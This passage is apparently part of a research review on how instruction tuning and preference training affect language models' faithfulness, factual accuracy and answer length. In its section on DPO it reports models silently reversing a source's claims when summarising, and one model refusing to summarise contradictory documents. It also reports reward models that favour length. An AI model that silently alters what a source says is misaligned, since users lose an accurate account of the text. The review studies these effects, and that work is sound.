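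Without any instruction about sources, the models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed false statements far more often than the small tuned models tested by Pandere and colleagues. In a larger test with 450 questions, GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence 98.4% of the time and Claude 99.1%. Many of the facts were obscure, and GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result, though, because GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right when another version of the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer. The scoring searched replies for the relevant names, so it may have misread some that mentioned the false name only to correct it. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that tuned models generally resist bare statements.

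### FaithEval's three conditions

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, placed planted falsehoods alongside two other problems that a search system can cause. Their benchmark has about 4,900 questions in three groups:

| Condition | Questions | What the text contains | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Related material, but not the answer | "Unknown" |
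| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Documents that support different answers | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Invented evidence against a well-known fact | The false answer |

In every condition, the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context. For the first two groups, it also specifies when to reply "unknown" or "conflict". Ming and colleagues report that tuned models did much better than base models in their first experiments, so they ran the full tests only on tuned models. They give no figures for the base models, but the reported difference agrees with the results of Han and colleagues, whose prompts also pointed to the document.

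The 18 models tested date from 2024 or earlier. When the answer was missing from the passage, accuracy was 14 to 68 points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%, so it nearly always gave an answer when it should have replied "unknown". With inconsistent documents, the GPT-4 models averaged 89% and the Phi-3 models 6%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

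GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the counterfactual group's science questions correctly without a source, but gave the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time when given one. Ming and colleagues treat this as a serious gap in faithfulness, and it is one by the benchmark's own instruction, which told the model to use only the text. But the expected answers would seldom leave a user better off. One example asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. The other two conditions reward behaviour that is useful in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent family of models, includes those two in its evaluation and omits the counterfactual questions.

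Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested a sample of FaithEval's counterfactual questions on five current models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a source, and they did not tell the models to rely on the text. FaithEval's falsehoods were the least persuasive in the study. On every other set, models adopted the false answer in most cases. Those sets included new documents that argue for plausible wrong answers in health, psychology and economics. A model may therefore score low on FaithEval's counterfactual questions mainly because the falsehoods are easy to spot.

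### Whether a model should accept the falsehood

In these studies, "faithful" covers at least three behaviours: following the format a task asks for, using a relevant passage, and accepting a planted falsehood. The leaderboard's gains after tuning came largely from models following the format better. Both base and tuned models usually take their answer from a passage if it is coherent. Evidence on whether models accept planted falsehoods is mixed, with results depending on how the falsehood is worded and what the prompt tells the model to do with it. Tuning makes models better at following an instruction to stick to a source, but that is only part of being faithful.

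A model that rejects a falsehood in the supplied text can also get a lower faithfulness score, which may explain part of Mistral-7B's fall on NQ-Swap after tuning. Always trusting parametric knowledge would be no better than always trusting the text, because a document that contradicts the model may be newer than its training data. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that both policies do harm, and adds that a language model used as a judge may be biased by its own knowledge when a text contradicts that knowledge.

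Luo and colleagues argue that a model's response should mention any conflict between the supplied text and the model's knowledge, whichever answer it gives. In their multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses mentioned one. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In a second test, the models had to use false documents in realistic tasks, such as updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question.

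Many faithfulness scores would penalise a model for warning that the passage is wrong. Suppose a model replies, "The passage names London as the capital, but the capital is Paris." The passage supports the first claim but not the second, so a claim-by-claim check against the passage gives this reply 0.5, while a reply that repeats the falsehood gets 1.

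## Training experiments on instruction data and preferences

Developers often change the data, the training method and the usual answer length together between released models. Researchers can separate these influences by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are weak by current standards. Those from 2026 used newer models, but most of the ones researchers trained themselves still have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

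### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) took base models from 2023, mainly from the Llama 2 family, and tuned each in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them fixed and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that modify their effect. The tuning datasets ranged from 1,000 to 326,000 instructions with responses, and the researchers did no preference training.

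To see what each method had changed, the team compared the tuned model's choices with the base model's. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The tuned model first wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then gave the base model the same instruction and the same response up to each point, and checked where it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen:

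- A token is unshifted if the base model also ranks it first.
- A token is marginal if the base model ranks it second or third.
- A token is shifted if the base model ranks it lower than third.

Suppose a tuned model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the base model, given "The capital of Australia is", also ranks "Canberra" as the most likely next token, that token is unshifted, even if the base model would never have started the sentence on its own.

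Models tuned with LoRA usually chose the same tokens as the base model would have. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However" and "typically", and did not grow with more tuning data. Full fine-tuning produced larger differences throughout the sentence. LoRA therefore seems to have taught the models mainly how to start a response, while the content still came from base training.

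GPT-4 Turbo then scored answers to 800 prompts for factuality, from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Base model | Tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tulu 2, 326,000 examples | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| Llama-2-13B | Tulu 2, 326,000 examples | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | Tulu 2, 326,000 examples | 4.43 | 3.75 |
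| Mistral-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 4.29 | 1.20 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades a model's knowledge. The Mistral result calls for caution, because the fully fine-tuned model also scored only 1.77 for clarity, compared with 4.88 after LoRA, so it had lost more than factual knowledge. The team used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, for both methods. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than LoRA, so some of these models may simply have been trained too aggressively. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B, which also had preference training, scored 4.34 for factuality, well above any version of that model that the team tuned. Tuning therefore does not inevitably lead to low factuality.

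### Imitating the length of expert answers

The same study describes "style imitation", in which a model picks up the general manner of its tuning data, including answer length. One of the datasets, LIMA, has 1,000 examples, many of them detailed answers from question-and-answer forums and how-to guides. The table compares the average length, in tokens, of the training answers and of the answers Llama-2-7B wrote after full fine-tuning on them.

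| Tuning data | Training answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| LIMA-Simple (shortened LIMA) | 523 | 542 |
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |

The people who wrote the long answers in LIMA generally knew enough to fill them. A model can learn to write at that length without having the same knowledge, and it then keeps writing after it has used up what it knows. When asked to explain probability, the LIMA-tuned model began with a correct definition, but then claimed that the usual symbol for probability is the Greek letter pi and gave a financial formula that adds a rate of return to a "probability of ruin".

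Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the long training answers were responsible. They had GPT-4 cut the answers down to their essential content, producing LIMA-Simple, and tuned the model again on this dataset. The new model answered the probability question with the definition and two general remarks. Four evaluators with doctorates compared the two fully fine-tuned models' answers, checking each factual phrase against outside sources. The team concludes from their judgements that shorter training answers significantly reduce hallucination, which here means false content.

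GPT-4's scores support this only in part. With LoRA, factuality rose from 2.94 to 3.16 when the training answers were shorter. With full fine-tuning, which produced the two models that the evaluators had compared, factuality did not improve (2.32 to 2.31) and depth fell from 1.93 to 1.64. A single score for a whole answer may be too coarse to reflect one fewer false detail.

The human check could also miss details. The paper presents a long answer about who created Superman as accurate, but the answer dates the first Superman cartoon to August 30, 1941. The cartoon came out on September 26 of that year. The short answer gives only the creators and the year, so it doesn't contain this error.

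Training on shorter answers also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. When asked for extinct species of bear, the LIMA-Simple model listed the polar bear, the sun bear and "black-legged kittens", and the LIMA model gave a much longer list that was just as wrong.

### Errors that resemble the tuning data

Some errors also appeared in short answers, and many looked like fragments of the tuning data. After full fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, a model answered that Jim Henson created Superman. Dolly contains a question about who created *Sesame Street*, and Henson's name comes first in the answer. Another answer named the Cheshire Cat as the smallest breed of dog, and a list of cartoon cats in Dolly includes it. The LoRA versions answered both questions correctly.

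The evaluators marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or not useful. A text search found about 72% of these phrases in the tuning data. Since some matches could be coincidental, the evaluators read the matching examples and judged whether the model had taken the phrase from an example about a similar concept. They judged that it had for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models and 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

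These percentages include some phrases that were marked for reasons other than being false. When one user asked what music would help with falling asleep, the model repeated general sleep advice from its tuning data. The evaluators marked the advice because it didn't answer the question, although it was reasonable.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the link to the tuning data as causal, but they base this on the evaluators' judgement. A direct test would remove the *Sesame Street* example, retrain the model and check whether it still answered Henson. The team reworded the questions instead. One rewording of the Superman question produced Chester Gould, and another produced Jerry Siegel with Bill Finger. Both answers are wrong, and neither mentions Henson. Full fine-tuning may have made the model less able to recall the right answer, in which case the *Sesame Street* example would explain only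 which wrong name it gave first. The large difference between the two training methods is harder to dismiss, because both sets of models used the same data.

Training examples can also make an answer unfaithful to its source. One news passage reported that wage gains had fallen slightly, but a tuned model included "Higher wages" in its summary. The evaluators traced the phrase to a training example about raising the minimum wage.

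### Training for grounding, then for instructions

Most of those prompts had no source, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested faithfulness directly by training LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, in two stages. They first trained it on grounded tasks, which were answering questions from passages and summarising news articles. They then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions, excluding examples that came with a source.

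The team measured faithfulness in two ways. For extractive questions, where the answer should be a phrase copied from the passage, an answer scored 1 if it appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise. For abstractive tasks, which call for summaries or full sentences, a classifier checked each sentence of the answer and estimated how strongly some sentence in the source implied it. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed instructions on separate, open-ended prompts.

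The second stage raised the instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness on the abstractive tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.55, although the prompts included an instruction not to add information. The drop on extractive questions was small. Word overlap with the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so measuring overlap alone would have hidden nearly all of the drop in faithfulness.

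The responses in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries and 23 for the sentence-length answers in the first stage. The model's own answers became longer too. To test whether length explained the loss of faithfulness, Wu and colleagues separately scored answers no longer than the reference and answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and further in the long one, so length explains some of the loss but not all of it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model determined which questions got short answers, and those questions may have differed in kind from the rest.

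The starting faithfulness score of 0.82 came from a model that had just been trained on these kinds of task, and unrelated training afterwards can weaken a recently learned skill. The comparison leaves out LLaMA-7B as it was before the first stage, so it shows that instruction tuning can weaken the effect of earlier training for grounding, but not that it makes an ordinary base model less faithful. The result is therefore compatible with the leaderboard of Hong and colleagues, where most tuned models scored higher for faithfulness than their base models.

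Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on chat data, and trained it on the tasks with sources. The first two rows of the table show the effect of this training, and the other rows show attempts to combine the two skills.

| Training added to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, abstractive | Faithfulness, extractive | Following instructions |
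|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with sources only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Tasks with sources mixed with instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET with 8,000 examples | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then RESET with 2,000 examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Vicuna scored 0.10 on extractive questions partly because of format. It did not follow the team's prompt template, and a full sentence scores zero on this measure even if everything in it comes from the passage. Instruction following fell from 0.79 to 0.49 partly because the new training made answers shorter. Among answers whose length had hardly changed, the relative fall was 22.0% instead of 36.8%.

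Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the conflict. The model trained on the mixture scored 0.02 points lower on abstractive faithfulness than the one trained on sources alone, and 0.04 points lower on instruction following than the original Vicuna. The trade-off thus came mostly from training on only one kind of task.

RESET, the team's remedy, starts from the mixed model. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, with different settings for how randomly it chooses tokens. Automatic judges then score every answer:

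score = s_task + 2 × s_instruction, for a general instruction

score = s_task + 2 × s_faithfulness, for a task with a source

Here s_task measures agreement with the reference answer. The best answer to each prompt goes into a small new training set, and the model trains on it once. In the version with 2,000 examples, the team sampled more answers per prompt and replaced GPT-4 with a weaker judge for instructions. Abstractive faithfulness reached 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the mixture.

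Part of that gain may come from the model adapting to the faithfulness measures, since the same measures were used to select the training answers and to score the final results. Some of the test sets were new to the model, which rules out simple memorisation, but nobody checked the answers by hand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Tuning with and without a source

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a source was present, whereas the mixture experiment also changed the tasks. They fully fine-tuned three base models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 29,000 instructions. One version of each model was trained with relevant passages next to the sentences they supported, and the other was trained on only the instructions and responses.

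The passages were visible during training, but the model had to predict only the response. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, explains that when the model also had to predict the passages, it tended to memorise their content and afterwards made less use of supplied text.

With a source in the prompt, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 question sets. The largest gains were on a set in which the passage contradicts well-known facts:

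| Base model | Average of 11 sets, tuned without and with passages | Contradictory passages, tuned without and with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.9 and 59.2 | 54.1 and 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 and 61.5 | 60.7 and 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 and 66.5 | 58.2 and 71.0 |

The benefit was not universal. For example, Qwen's score on HotpotQA fell from 60.0 to 54.2. These scores mostly measure whether an answer contains the expected information, so they don't show how much unsupported material the answer also contains.

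In a related test, Lee and colleagues used the same language models to build systems that describe images, and checked each claim in the captions. Accuracy fell towards the end of a caption in both versions, but it fell less in the one whose language model had been trained with passages. Learning to use a supplied text seems to have helped the models use an image too, including late in a long answer.

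The models also differed in what they attended to while writing an answer. The Llama-3.1 model trained with passages attended most to the source for 60.6% of tokens and most to its own earlier words for 31.7%. For the model trained without passages, the figures were 23.6% and 51.1%. Attention is only a rough sign of what a model uses, but this pattern is consistent with the scores.

Without a source at test time, the ranking reversed and the models trained without passages did better. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of examples gave the best balance in a single model. Lee and colleagues also tried routing prompts with a source to one model and prompts without a source to the other. Routing averaged 56.7 across both conditions, compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model. The 1.1-point gain is small given the need to maintain two models, although LoRA versions, which share one set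 of main parameters, showed a similar trend.

These results help to explain an earlier finding by Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, that as instruction tuning progresses, models rely less on a passage that conflicts with their parametric knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that the tuning data in that study contained no sources. Tuning on responses alone trains a model to answer from parametric knowledge, so it would be expected to rely somewhat less on supplied text.

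### Facts that are new to the model

Responses in the tuning data may state facts the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects factual correctness. They tuned a model on closed-book questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't know. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. Once it had learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before. Stopping the training early reduced the damage, because at that point the model had learned mainly the familiar facts.

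One interpretation is that repeated training on unfamiliar examples teaches a model the facts in them, but also teaches it to give answers that its parametric knowledge doesn't support. Expert answers would then be risky training material even when every sentence in them is true.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that a source can limit the effect. They trained models on false versions of facts that the models already knew, with or without a passage in the prompt stating the false version. Models trained without the passage absorbed more of the false information and forgot more of the true. When the passage is there, the model can take the new information from it, so training makes smaller changes to what is stored in the parameters.

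### Training on short factual answers

If models imitate the length of long training answers, they should imitate the length of short ones too. Shi, Kou and Zhou found a severe case of this in *InstructReplay* (November 2026). They trained three models that could already follow instructions (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 questions about facts from engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

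The models learned many of the facts but became terse everywhere. The table shows the mean change over the three models and two subjects.

| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (detailed instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
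| MMLU (academic subjects) | −0.4 | none | none |

The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without having the model write anything. That score barely changed, which suggests that the models kept most of their knowledge and had mainly changed how they responded. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote 155 words and met the condition. After training it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is not a letter and begins with a capital.

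On IFEval, success fell by 11 points for instructions about length, but by at least 55 points for instructions about structure or specific content. Scores on reasoning questions fell partly because the share of answers that the scoring software couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Answers within 25% of the original model's length failed least often, while much shorter and much longer answers both failed more often. A change in length therefore looks like a symptom of a broader change in behaviour.

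The paper's remedy, also called InstructReplay, first has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions. During the factual training, the new model also trains on these saved answers and is penalised when its next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. This reduced the average drop in score on the five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models still learned about as many facts, gaining 15.5 points on the new questions compared with 15.2 under ordinary training.

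The saved answers mattered because they were the model's own. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with the instruction dataset's answers, the average loss was 7.5 points, versus 3.1 in the closest comparison, which used the model's own answers and the same training rule. With the dataset's answers, the models still wrote mathematics answers of the original length but lost 4.3 points there, so keeping the length the same does not by itself preserve ability.

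LoRA again did less damage than full fine-tuning, this time with a learning rate ten times higher, but the model also learned much less. It lost 13.7 points on the general tests and gained only 5.1 on the new questions. The advantage that Ghosh and colleagues found for LoRA may also come partly from changing the model less, which makes harm less likely.

All three models have about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and other language models judged whether they had learned the facts. The study also doesn't measure faithfulness to a source. It is relevant here because it shows that tuning can make a model's usual answers much longer or shorter, whatever the user asks for.

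### Rewards for length

Preference training can lengthen answers even without long examples to imitate, because the reward may favour length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on three public datasets of helpfulness preferences. Longer answers tended to receive higher rewards, and much of the rise in reward during reinforcement learning came from the model writing more. Replacing the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length reproduced most of the improvement in judges' ratings that ordinary preference training had brought.

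That experiment shows that judges can easily mistake length for quality, but not that the extra sentences were false. It also concerns early public preference data, although Olmo 3's developers still had to filter their preference pairs for length in 2025.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue that both main stages of tuning can make a model less factually accurate. Instruction tuning does so when the training responses contain facts that are new to the model, as Gekhman and colleagues found. Preference training does so when the reward favours long, detailed answers, because a model can increase its reward by adding claims that it has no good basis for.

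A pilot experiment on writing biographies supports the first part of the argument. The team tuned a model on biographies it had written itself, and separately on more accurate ones written using retrieved documents. The model was less accurate after training on the more accurate biographies. Those texts contained details that the model could not have known, and Ghosh and colleagues suspected the same of long expert answers. FLAME therefore has the model write its own training responses for instructions that ask for facts, and adds factual accuracy to the preferences.

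The two causes can reinforce each other. Long expert responses can train a model to write beyond the facts it has learned, and a reward for detail can then make it do so more often. If a developer fixes only the instruction data, the problem may return during preference training.

### Following faithfulness through the stages

Rewards can also affect how a model treats source material. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues studied models that change or leave out a source's claim without saying so, which differs from the unsupported additions a long answer may contain.

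The team wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair have the same layout and wording and present their main claim as the result of a large study. One claim agrees with what models generally believe, and the other contradicts it. The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, and it could add a clearly separate disclaimer. This avoids penalising a model for pointing out an error openly. The main measure is the difference between the two conditions:

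FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of contradictory documents (%)

A model that is faithful to 98% of the agreeing documents and 75% of the contradictory ones has a gap of 23 points. All 22 model versions tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often refused to summarise contradictory documents, had the largest gap. Larger models tended to have larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family.

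The developers of some open models had released the versions from each stage of training. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the public Tulu 3 data, once with the safety examples and once without.

| Model | Gap after instruction tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the team's own training | 9.7 | 21.8 |
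| Llama-3.1-8B, without safety examples | 8.7 | 20.2 |

A gap appears after instruction tuning and grows in every row with DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not close the gap in any model family. The rewards in this stage came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. After it, the gap was 23.2 points for Tulu 3 8B and 31.4 points for Tulu 3 70B.

DPO also made the changes harder to notice. On documents about health, science and social bias, the share of faithful summaries from Tulu 3 70B fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that reversed the source's claim without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

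Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training, which teaches models not to repeat harmful claims. Their controlled run gives that explanation limited support. Removing the safety examples improved faithfulness after DPO by 7.5 points on the sensitive documents, but it reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2. On documents about ordinary facts and mathematics, faithfulness fell slightly. Most of the gap in this run must therefore have another cause, likely the model's tendency to rely on its own knowledge over the text.

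The reward model did not generally favour rewriting either. It scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs about subjective matters, such as politics, and in 78.6% of pairs about sensitive ones, where the models were least faithful.

The clearest causal evidence comes from changing the preferences. The team rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the preferred response to a contradictory document was a faithful summary, and repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the 9.7 points before DPO. Changing the preferred responses can therefore remove nearly all of the gap that DPO adds, while the part that arises in instruction tuning remains. The experiment can't show whether DPO is worse than other methods of preference training, because the team didn't use another method to train a model on the same pairs.

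The carefully written documents may also exaggerate how models behave in ordinary use. On 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time with a direct prompt, but silent reversals almost disappeared, with two in 4,592 responses across both types of prompt. The models mostly softened the claims, for example by reporting as opinion what the post had stated as fact.

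In one test, asking for faithfulness in the prompt helped ten of the fifteen models and made the other five worse. Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points. Before, it had often reported a source's claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction not to add knowledge, opinion or judgement ruled out the disclaimer too.

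## Experiments that vary the length of the answer

Training a model to write longer answers changes its parameters as well as its style, so the training experiments can't isolate the effect of length. A more direct test keeps the model fixed and changes only the length requested in the prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model had no source, so the experiment measures factual correctness, not faithfulness.

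### The checker

To score the answers, the team built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which splits an answer into atomic claims and checks each in up to two steps. A language model first compares the claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support it, another model rewrites the claim so it makes sense on its own, searches Google once, and looks for support in the titles and extracts of the top five results. A claim that fails both steps counts as a factual error.

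The second step recovers true claims that the Wikipedia page omits. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty may name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects that claim because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, although the film's page does.

Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from 18 biographies written by GPT-4o and two weaker models. BAFE matched the annotators' majority verdict on 89.31% of claims, SAFE on 84.48%, and FActScore on 69.97%. BAFE took about 7 minutes and 7 cents per answer, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE.

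BAFE therefore disagreed with people on more than 10% of claims. That is a larger share than it marked as errors in GPT-4o's biographies at the lengths reported below, so the error rates are uncertain. The comparison between lengths is safer, but only if BAFE is equally reliable on short and long answers. It may be less reliable on long ones because they contain more obscure details, and evidence for a true but obscure detail is less likely to appear on one page or in a search extract.

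### What the added text is worth

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages include the opening of each answer, so they understate how much worse the added text is. Suppose the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and a 100-word biography contains 20 claims. The first three rows below apply these assumptions to the published precision figures, and the last two are differences between rows.

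| Text | Claims | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-word biography | 20 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 94.5% |
| 200-word biography | 40 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 92.2% |
| 500-word biography | 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 90.5% |
| Second hundred words | 20 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 89.9% |
| Next three hundred words | 60 | 53.6 | 6.4 | 89.4% |

The 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many false claims as the 100-word one, and 4.8 times as many true ones. The choice of 20 claims doesn't affect these ratios, but the assumption that the number of claims grows in proportion to length does. GPT-4o wrote each version separately, so the "second hundred words" are the difference between two answers rather than an actual passage.

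By this estimate, the text added in the last three hundred words is hardly less precise than the text added in the second hundred. The average falls mostly because later text dilutes an unusually accurate opening. Another of the team's tests fits this explanation. The first sentence of a biography had a precision of 97.08% and the second 92.01%, while all the text after the first sentence averaged 90.79%.

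### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. Under error propagation, one mistake leads to others. Under the long-context explanation, the model becomes less accurate because its own text makes the context longer. Under "facts exhaustion", the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less reliable ones.

To look for error propagation, the team marked each claim 0 if supported and 1 if not, then measured whether errors cluster. If *x_t* is the mark of claim *t*, *x̄* the average mark and *N* the number of claims, the autocorrelation at a distance of *k* claims is:

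r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

The upper sum runs from t = 1 to N − k and the lower one from 1 to N. A value near 0 means that an error does little to predict whether the claim *k* places later is also wrong. For neighbouring claims, the value was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. For claims further apart, it was close to zero. Even the small effect between neighbours may not be propagation, because one wrong detail in a sentence can make two of its claims false.

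The team then deliberately changed facts in the first sentence of a biography, for instance moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision dropped by 14 points in the first sentence but by only half a point in the second, and over the whole continuation it was slightly higher than normal (91.17% against 90.79%). This is good evidence that a small early error does little to reduce later precision. However, a wrong birth date is unlikely to make a model get a career wrong, and a false profession might do more harm.

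To test the long-context explanation, the team had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They varied the first section from about 100 to 500 words and scored only the second, whose precision stayed between 92.2% and 92.8%. A few hundred words of preceding text therefore made little difference, though the test didn't cover much longer documents. The result is also evidence against error propagation, since a longer first section should contain more errors that could carry over into the second.

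To test facts exhaustion, the team compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same amounts. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, depending on the topics. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.02% to 88.27%.

Those gains are small, but they matter here because precision in the main experiment fell by only 1.7 points between 200 and 500 words. Total length was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write on each topic. That supports exhaustion better than either alternative, but only indirectly. Nobody measured how well GPT-4o knew the facts it added, and BAFE's evidence may run out along with the model's knowledge, because people's childhoods are often poorly documented. If the model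 were steadily running out of facts, the added text should also keep getting worse, but the estimates of 89.9% and 89.4% show almost no decline. GPT-4o may have avoided running out by moving on to new topics.

Exhaustion can't fully explain the results for other models and tasks. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares answers to single questions with answers to one long query that asks for the same facts. Almost all the models were more accurate on the single questions. The long query specified which facts to give, so the models were not choosing less familiar ones to fill space. Accuracy was lower for facts requested later, and both errors and correct answers tended to come in runs, so error propagation seems to have played a larger role than it did in GPT-4o's biographies.

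Answers of nearly the same length can also have different error rates. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adjusted how models chose their words partway through a response. The share of later claims without support on the web fell by 13 to 33 percentage points, while length stayed within 0.5%. The researchers picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice.

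### How far the result from GPT-4o extends

Zhao and colleagues ran all their experiments, except the autocorrelation analysis, on one version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The experiments show that requesting more words lowered that model's factual precision on two descriptive tasks. They don't show how large the effect is in current models and, because there was no base model for comparison, they don't show whether tuning causes it.

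On some tasks, asking for a shorter answer makes it less accurate. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that most models produced more misinformation when told to be concise. Its judges are language models, which tend to favour long answers, so the team reviewed 50 verdicts with the instruction and 50 without it. They found three errors in each group, which gives no sign that the judges caused the difference. Giskard, which developed the benchmark, reported a drop of up to 20% in resistance to hallucination, according to digit.fyi. One possible reason is that correcting a misconception takes more words than repeating it, so a short reply to a misleading question may leave out the correction. This differs from biographies, where a shorter answer can leave out doubtful details.

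### Wordy answers and uncertainty

Models that have been told to be concise sometimes give responses that could be shorter without losing meaning. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they are unsure.

To make this easy to measure, they used only questions with reference answers of one to three tokens, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. Their prompt asked for a single phrase and, in most tests, for three words. Four of the five question sets supplied a source, such as a research paper, a whole book or 30 documents with the answer in the middle, and the fifth adapted MMLU so that its options served as hints.

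All 14 models gave verbose answers on every set, averaging about one answer in three. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%. GPT-4o averaged 29.39%, and the 50.40% in the paper's abstract is its rate on questions about books and film scripts alone. The paper also gives an average of 74.19% for Mistral-7B, which can't be right, because that model's rate was below 64% on every set.

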